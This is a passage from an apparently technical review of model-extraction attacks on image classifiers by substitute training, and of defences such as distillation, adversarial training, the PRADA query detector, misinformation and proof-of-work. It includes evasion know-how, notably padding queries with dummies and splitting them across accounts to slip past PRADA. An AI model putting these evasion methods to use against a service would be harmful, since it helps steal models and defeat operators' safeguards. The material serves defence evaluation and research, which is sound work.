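Much of the later research uses substitute training to steal what a model can do, so that the thief no longer has to pay for its predictions. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, judged the method by that standard. They divided the substitute's accuracy on test images by the oracle's, so that 1 means a copy as accurate as the original. They compared four ways of making queries:

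- Jacobian-based dataset augmentation from 100 seed images
- random noise
- Knockoff Nets, an attack by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz that sends the oracle real pictures from a different public collection
- MAZE, their own attack, which trains a second network to generate images on which the substitute and the oracle disagree.

| Oracle's task | Jacobian-based augmentation | Random noise | Knockoff Nets | MAZE |
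|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| House numbers | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Traffic signs | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

On house numbers and traffic signs, queries built from real photographs did worse than noise. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to synthetic images that are too similar to the seed photographs. A hundred seed photographs cover only a few of the ways a sign can look, and shifting their pixels does not add new angles, distances or lighting.

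The comparison puts the 2016 method at a disadvantage. The method had 100 seeds for 43 traffic signs, about two per sign, while Papernot and colleagues used 500 or 1,000 seeds. Six rounds from 100 seeds use 6,400 labels, whereas Knockoff Nets used a full training set of 50,000 or 60,000 images and MAZE used 30 million queries. MAZE also relies on the oracle's probabilities. But Kariyappa and colleagues found that the augmentation method stopped improving after six rounds, so a larger query budget alone would not have closed the gap.

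Kariyappa and colleagues did not measure whether adversarial images made with these substitutes transfer to the oracle, so the low accuracy ratios do not show that they would fail to. Accuracy depends on the substitute's labels for unaltered images, while transfer depends on its gradients, and the two can diverge widely, as they did in the traffic-sign runs by Juuti and colleagues. A near-perfect copy by MAZE's measure can classify images about as accurately as the oracle, but how well its adversarial images transfer would still need to be tested.

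### A baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the method mainly as a standard attack for testing defences, usually under the abbreviation JBDA (Jacobian-based dataset augmentation). The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls it "seminal" and lists it among the attacks that start from real data. *ComMark* (2025) describes a watermark for detecting copied models and tests the watermark against several extraction attacks, including JBDA. *D-ADD* (2025), which describes a defence against copying, notes that attacks of this type produce inaccurate copies because they were designed to make adversarial examples.

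Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed recent figures in *DeepTracer*. They too designed a watermark, a hidden response to certain composite images that an owner can look for in a suspected copy. For each of three tasks, they attacked ten differently watermarked oracles with Jacobian-based augmentation, Knockoff Nets and DFME, which generates all its queries. The table shows the range of the copies' accuracies when the oracles returned only labels.

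| Oracle's task | Oracles' accuracy | Jacobian-based augmentation | Knockoff Nets | DFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 86–92% | 81–84% | 38–65% | 25–70% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 81–86% | 52–58% | 59–75% | 16–47% |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred classes | 41–59% | 10–15% | 19–34% | 2–7% |

The nine-year-old method produced the best copies on clothing and the second-best on the photographs, but its results on CIFAR-10 vary widely between studies. Starting from 100 seeds, Kariyappa and colleagues got a substitute with 25% accuracy, and Moshruba and Parsa got one with 24% agreement. Yang and colleagues got more than twice that from what they describe as a small subset of the oracle's training images. The name "JBDA" does not specify the number of seeds, the training schedule or the architecture, so a new attack that beats it may have beaten a weak version.

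Yang and colleagues also ran the method with the oracle's probabilities, which raised the copies' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 54% and 70%. Like Kariyappa and colleagues, they report the copies' accuracy but not whether adversarial images made with the copies also fooled the oracle. Current use of the method as a baseline therefore adds little evidence about how well it serves that original purpose.

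This inconsistency is widespread. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another. The papers report different subsets of accuracy, agreement and transfer. They also differ in how they make adversarial images for the transfer test and in which images they alter. Of the 47 papers, 45 test on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10.

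### Checking a claimed success

These are the things to establish before accepting a transfer rate or comparing it with another:

1. **Epsilon.** Find the perturbation size and the scale on which the pixels run, and whether the attacker took one step or several. Look at the altered images too, since a rate means little if people can no longer read them.
2. **Noise control.** Look for the rate that random changes of the same size produce on the same oracle. If the claim concerns a chosen wrong class, compare it with the share that would land there by chance.
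3. **Clean error.** Check whether the rate counts changed labels or wrong labels, which include the oracle's ordinary mistakes. Check the denominator as well, because Oliynyk and colleagues define transfer only over images that fool the substitute, while Papernot and colleagues counted every altered image.
4. **Seed source.** Ask whether the seeds overlap with the oracle's training data, or with the images used for testing. Two photographs of the same physical sign count as an overlap.
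5. **Target type.** A logistic regression fails under almost any attack of this kind. The claim is stronger if the oracle is a convolutional network with high accuracy and if a substitute trained without queries does clearly worse.
6. **Queries counted.** Add up the labels for seeds, synthetic images, repeated requests and any validation set. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend including the last of these, and they divide the number of queries by the size of the oracle's training set. The best MetaMind attack used about 0.2 queries per training image on that measure, and the digit attack by Juuti and colleagues used 1.9.

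Applied to three of the results above, the checks give:

| | Papernot and colleagues, Amazon | Juuti and colleagues, digits | Moshruba and Parsa, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate, any wrong class | 96.19% | 57.4% | 43.7% |
| Epsilon | 0.3, one step | 0.25, 11 steps | 64/255, 11 steps, on a scale that may halve it |
| Same-size random noise | not reported | 7.5% | not reported |
| Oracle's clean error | 7.83%, included in the rate | about 2% | 19.8%, excluded from the rate |
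| Seeds | 100 MNIST test images | 100 digits outside the oracle's training set | 100 training images, which the oracle may have seen |
| Images altered | 10,000 test images | the 100 seeds | 1,000 test images |
| Oracle | logistic regression | two convolutional layers | two convolutional layers |
| Labels for training | 800 | 102,400 | 102,400 |

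## Defences tested against substitute training

The operator of a hosted classifier can defend it by making the model harder to fool, watching for suspicious queries, or making the answers less useful to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues tested only the first approach. They thought detection was unpromising because colluding users could split the queries among themselves.

### Hiding the gradient

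Some defences make a model look robust by gradient masking, which hides or flattens the model's gradients without removing its errors. The fast gradient sign method then cannot determine which way to change each pixel, so a direct attack fails even though images that would fool the model still exist. Substitute training gets around this because the attacker uses the gradients of their own unmasked model and relies on the resulting images to transfer to the oracle.

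Gradient masking can be unintentional, as in a nearest-neighbour classifier. The classifier's output label stays the same until a different training image becomes the closest one, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can replace the single closest image with an average over all the training images, weighted towards the closer ones. This smoothed version has a usable gradient, and adversarial images made with it often fool the original classifier.

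In defensive distillation, the operator trains a network whose raw class scores are divided by a number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The operator then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and deploys the second network without the division. A network needs scores about ten times larger than usual to be confident at T = 10, and softmax receives these large scores directly after deployment.

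If an ordinary two-class network's scores differ by 4, it gives the top class a probability p of 0.982. The gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, as in the three-pixel example, and here that factor is 0.018. If the scores are ten times larger, they differ by 40 and 1 − p is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds p to exactly 1, so the gradient comes out as zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged. But multiplying both scores by ten doesn't change which one is larger, so the two networks return the same label for every image. An attacker who sees only labels would therefore train the same substitute against either network.

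Real distillation also changes the weights in other ways, so Papernot and colleagues tested it. The hosted services offered no way to distil a model, so the researchers trained local MNIST oracles with design A at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Distillation protected these oracles against direct attacks with the fast gradient sign method. The same method succeeded at every temperature when the researchers applied it to a substitute trained on the oracle's labels and used the resulting images against the oracle.

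### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial images, correctly labelled, to the training data. Papernot and colleagues did this with a local MNIST oracle. After each batch of ordinary digits, they made adversarial versions with the fast gradient sign method and trained on those too. They then attacked the oracle in two ways, directly and through a substitute:

| Share of images that succeeded | Trained at ε = 0.15, attacked at 0.3 | Trained at 0.15, attacked at 0.4 | Trained at 0.3, attacked at 0.3 | Trained at 0.3, attacked at 0.4 |
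|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute's images, tested on the oracle | 38.54% | 71.25% | 1.31% | 10.30% |
| Direct attack on the oracle | 10.12% | 43.29% | 0.91% | 29.56% |
| Substitute's images, tested on the substitute | 94.91% | 99.75% | 93.55% | 99.48% |

After adversarial training at ε = 0.15, the oracle was fooled more often by images made with the substitute's gradient than by images made with its own. An operator can treat such a result as a warning that the defence has probably hidden the gradient, because an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who sees only its labels.

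Training at ε = 0.15 may have given almost no protection against the substitute. The defended oracle mislabelled 38.54% of the substitute's images at ε = 0.3 and 71.25% at 0.4. An undefended oracle of design A mislabelled 22.35% at 0.25 and 75.74% at 0.4, which gives about 40% at 0.3 by linear interpolation. The comparison is rough because the researchers do not state the defended oracle's design.

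Training at 0.3 worked much better. The transfer rate fell to 1.31% at the same attack size and 10.30% at 0.4, although the images still fooled the substitute more than 93% of the time. Papernot and colleagues concluded that making a model robust only to small or infinitesimal changes is a form of gradient masking, which an attacker can evade by using a substitute, while making it robust to larger, finite changes can stop the attack.

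The 1.31% still calls for caution. The researchers trained and tested the oracle with the same one-step method. The iterated version would be a fairer test, since it more than doubled the one-step success rate when Juuti and colleagues repeated the attack on undefended digits. The researchers also do not report how many ordinary digits the defended oracles mislabelled. The protection weakened quickly against perturbations larger than those used in training, and the direct attack succeeded 29.56% of the time at 0.4.

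### Retraining Google's model

Adversarial training also failed on Google's service. Papernot and colleagues added adversarial images to the MNIST training file and had Google train a new model, which labelled 91.25% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 92% for the original. They then trained a new neural network substitute against it with the plain method, and report that the retrained model misclassified 94.2% of the adversarial images made with the substitute after three augmentations and 100% after six. The original model's rates against the same type of substitute were 84.50% and 97.17%, so retraining may have made the model more vulnerable, though each rate comes from one run.

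This only approximated adversarial training, which makes new adversarial images against the current model at every training step. Google's service couldn't do that. The researchers also suspected that Google used a shallow model, which may be too simple to learn to resist adversarial changes. If so, an operator would gain more by replacing the model than by adding to its training data. In Juuti and colleagues' tests, a network with three convolutional layers was far harder to fool than a logistic regression.

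### When the substitute attack fails

An operator might conclude that a defence is sound if it withstands substitute training. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, tested this on four defences that hide gradients or reject suspicious images:

- **Random feature nullification** blanks a random half of the pixels before each classification.
- **Thermometer encoding** replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which has no useful gradient.
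- **SafetyNet** adds a detector that examines activations inside the network.
- **Defense-GAN** replaces each image with the closest one that a generator trained on real digits can produce, and rejects images that it can't reproduce well.

They ran the 2016 method with 150 seeds and six rounds, then their own attack, which repeatedly checks each image against the defended model. For the first three defences, they trained this attack's substitutes on the model's raw class scores, and for SafetyNet on the detector's scores too, neither of which a label-only attacker can see. Defense-GAN answers queries slowly, so they tried this version on only 15 digits and succeeded on 80% of them. The table gives the result of a second version, whose substitute they trained on noisy digits with their true labels, without querying Defense-GAN. Against the two defences that reject images, an image counted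 as a success only if it also got past the detector.

| Defence | Images | Substitute training | Hashemi and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature nullification | digits | 47% at ε = 0.25 | 94% at ε = 0.25 |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 32% at ε = 32/255 | 100% |
| SafetyNet | digits | 0% at ε from 0.2 to 0.5 | 98% |
| Defense-GAN | digits | 7% at ε = 0.3 | 100% |

Where the last column gives no ε, the attack searched for a small total change instead of using a fixed one. On CIFAR-10 its changes had an average length of 2.79, compared with 6.83 for the substitute's images, and it succeeded more often. A defence can therefore reduce the 2016 attack's success rate to 0% and still fail almost completely against an attacker with slightly more access.

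The substitute rates are also hard to interpret because Hashemi and colleagues did not run substitute training against undefended versions of the same models. Moshruba and Parsa found that the method works poorly on CIFAR-10 even without a defence, so thermometer encoding may have contributed little to the 32%. An operator who tests a defence this way should first attack the undefended model with the same seeds and settings.

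### Watching the queries

Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA, a detector that examines how a client's queries relate to one another rather than judging single images. The distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and the researchers expected the distances between an ordinary client's queries to be distributed similarly.

For each new image, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier image from the same client that the model gave the same label. To save memory, it keeps only earlier images that were reasonably far from the others. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards those more than three standard deviations from the mean and runs the Shapiro-Wilk test on the rest. The test gives a number W between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold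 δ.

Jacobian-based queries stand out because the attacker makes each one by moving an earlier image a fixed step, whereas digits written by different people have no fixed spacing. With λ = 0.1, a 784-pixel image moves a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, or somewhat less if the attacker clips some pixels. Hundreds of queries then lie at nearly the same distance from their parent images, which produces a spike in the distribution of distances.

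The table shows how many queries each attack had made when PRADA detected it. Juuti and colleagues developed the version with random target classes as an improvement on the method.

| Oracle | Threshold δ | Original attack | Random target classes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 120 | 130 | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 430 | missed | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 430 | missed | 0.6% |
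| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 430 | 440 | 0.1%, leaving out image sequences |

The attacks started with 100 digits or 430 traffic-sign photographs, so PRADA caught the original method almost as soon as it moved on to synthetic images. If the operator blocks the client then, the attacker has only the substitute trained on those starting images. For traffic signs, with the original training settings, that substitute agreed with the oracle on 4.8% of photographs. Blocking the client would protect a logistic regression like Amazon's much less, because adversarial images made with an independently trained logistic regression fool it without any queries.

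The false-alarm rates are per block of 50 queries. A client who sends 6,000 images sends 120 blocks, so a rate of 0.6% would produce an average of 0.7 false alarms for that client. The rates also depend on what honest clients send. Juuti and colleagues simulated a car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches, which produces many similar images. PRADA raised many false alarms on these sequences at δ = 0.94, and the table's row for that setting leaves them out. An operator therefore has to set δ using their own customers' traffic, and for some services no setting may catch the improved attack without also blocking honest users.

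### Getting past the detector

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries so that the distances between queries follow a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues calculated that hiding 1,600 attack queries on the digit model would take 14,274 dummies, and hiding 6,680 on the traffic-sign model would take 41,160. At Amazon's old price, the digit attack would still cost only $1.59, including the dummies. Making the dummy images is harder. The researchers chose suitable distances without producing images to match them, and the four methods they tried for making such images all failed. Their counts are therefore lower bounds.

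An easier way to evade PRADA is to use several accounts. PRADA analyses each client separately and needs about 100 queries before it can raise an alarm, so an attacker could spread 800 queries over eight accounts, or 6,400 over 64, and stay below that limit on each one. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. An operator can counter this evasion only by making accounts hard to open or by linking accounts that belong to the same person.

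PRADA also depends on the attacker using synthetic images. Asokan, one of its designers, describes detection as ineffective otherwise in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*. An attacker with enough real images can avoid synthetic queries, though with 500 real digits the adversarial images transferred less well than after a long run of synthetic queries.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) rates the detector PRADA as good at catching large numbers of structured queries but likely to fail against attackers who imitate ordinary use. *FlowGuard* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors for energy systems, found that PRADA stopped working when the attacker coordinated several accounts. Another detector, FDINet, still worked against several accounts but had a false-positive rate of 53%. The study's own detector scores each query separately by how likely it would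 be among legitimate data and blocks the least likely ones, so splitting queries between accounts doesn't help the attacker.

The attacks in that study generate all their queries without real data. Jacobian-based queries start from real images and stay fairly close to them, so they could be harder to catch with a filter that looks for unusual inputs. Tests of defences that alter the model's answers also suggest that Jacobian-based attacks are harder to defend against.

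### Giving wrong answers

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, proposed giving wrong answers only to suspicious queries. The service uses the model's highest class probability to judge how familiar an image is. If the probability is above a threshold, the client gets the model's real answer, and if it is below, the client gets the answer of a second model that the operator has trained to be wrong. The service blends the two answers only very close to the threshold. With the published settings, the real answer already has more than 99% of the weight when the top probability is 0.005 above the threshold.

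Kariyappa and Qureshi found that a CIFAR-10 model tended to give Jacobian-based queries lower top probabilities than ordinary photographs, so the defence should affect many of them. But it protected much less against this attack than against Knockoff Nets, which sends pictures from unrelated collections. When the attacker trained on labels alone, the defence did about as well as, or slightly better than, prediction poisoning, an older defence that distorts the probabilities for every query.

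*Isolation and Induction* (2023) compares these defences and two others in the same setting, with 150 seeds from the oracle's training data and six rounds. The table shows the copy's accuracy when the attacker used only labels, so a lower accuracy means a better defence.

| Defence | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.77% | 67.80% | 25.59% |
| Prediction poisoning | 72.81% | 66.46% | 24.89% |
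| Adaptive misinformation | 73.17% | 66.28% | 25.12% |
| Ensemble of diverse models | 78.72% | 68.86% | 25.71% |
| Isolation and induction | 66.19% | 64.99% | 24.14% |

Adaptive misinformation made almost no difference. With the ensemble, in which a hidden rule picks one of several models to answer each query, the attacker got a better copy of the digit classifier than with no defence. *Isolation and Induction* attributes the weak results of such filters to the seeds, which keep the attacker's queries close to the training data. Its own defence trains the model itself to give uninformative answers to unfamiliar images. This lowered the copy's accuracy by 6.6 points on digits, but by less than 3 on the other two tasks.

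Prediction poisoning reduced the copy's accuracy on digits from 73.00% to 61.69% when the attacker trained on the full probabilities. The attacker can undo this by training on the top labels alone, which the defence rarely changes. Doing so brought the copy back to 72.81%. To hurt a label-only attacker, the operator has to change labels, which means giving some customers wrong answers.

Neither comparison of altered answers reports transfer rates for this attack, which an operator worried about adversarial images would need.

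### Making queries expensive

Dziedzic, Lu, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, leave the service's answers unchanged but make the client's computer do work to get them. Before releasing a label, the service requires the client to find text that, when added to a given string, produces a hash (a scrambled fingerprint of fixed length) starting with k zero bits. This takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, while the service can check the solution by computing one hash.

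The service gives harder puzzles to clients whose queries seem to reveal an unusual amount about the model. To estimate how much a query reveals, the operator trains many separate models on different parts of the training data and lets them vote on it. A query on which they disagree counts as more revealing. The service adds up these estimates for each client and compares the total with that of a typical customer. The table shows query times in seconds.

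| Source of the queries | Digits, 10,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 9,000 queries | House numbers, 24,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any client, without puzzles | 73.6 | 148.3 | 833.3 |
| Ordinary customer | 83.9 | 182.4 | 859.4 |
| Jacobian-based attack | 91.1 | 199.9 | 6,424 |
| Knockoff Nets | 21,283 | 23,921 | 33,413 |

The puzzles slowed Knockoff Nets by a factor of 40 to 290, but on digits and CIFAR-10 they delayed the Jacobian-based attacker by only 7 to 18 seconds more than an honest customer. On digits, the attacker's queries had a slightly lower total than the customer's, 2,422 against 2,576, because they started from real digits on which the voting models mostly agreed. On house numbers, the attacker's total was 11% higher, and because difficulty grows exponentially with the gap, the queries took nearly eight times as long as without puzzles. Even so, collecting 24,000 labels, thirty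 times the smallest budget used against Amazon and Google, took under two hours.

An attacker could keep each account's total low by spreading queries across several accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest assessing each query separately to prevent this, but they leave building and testing that version to future work.
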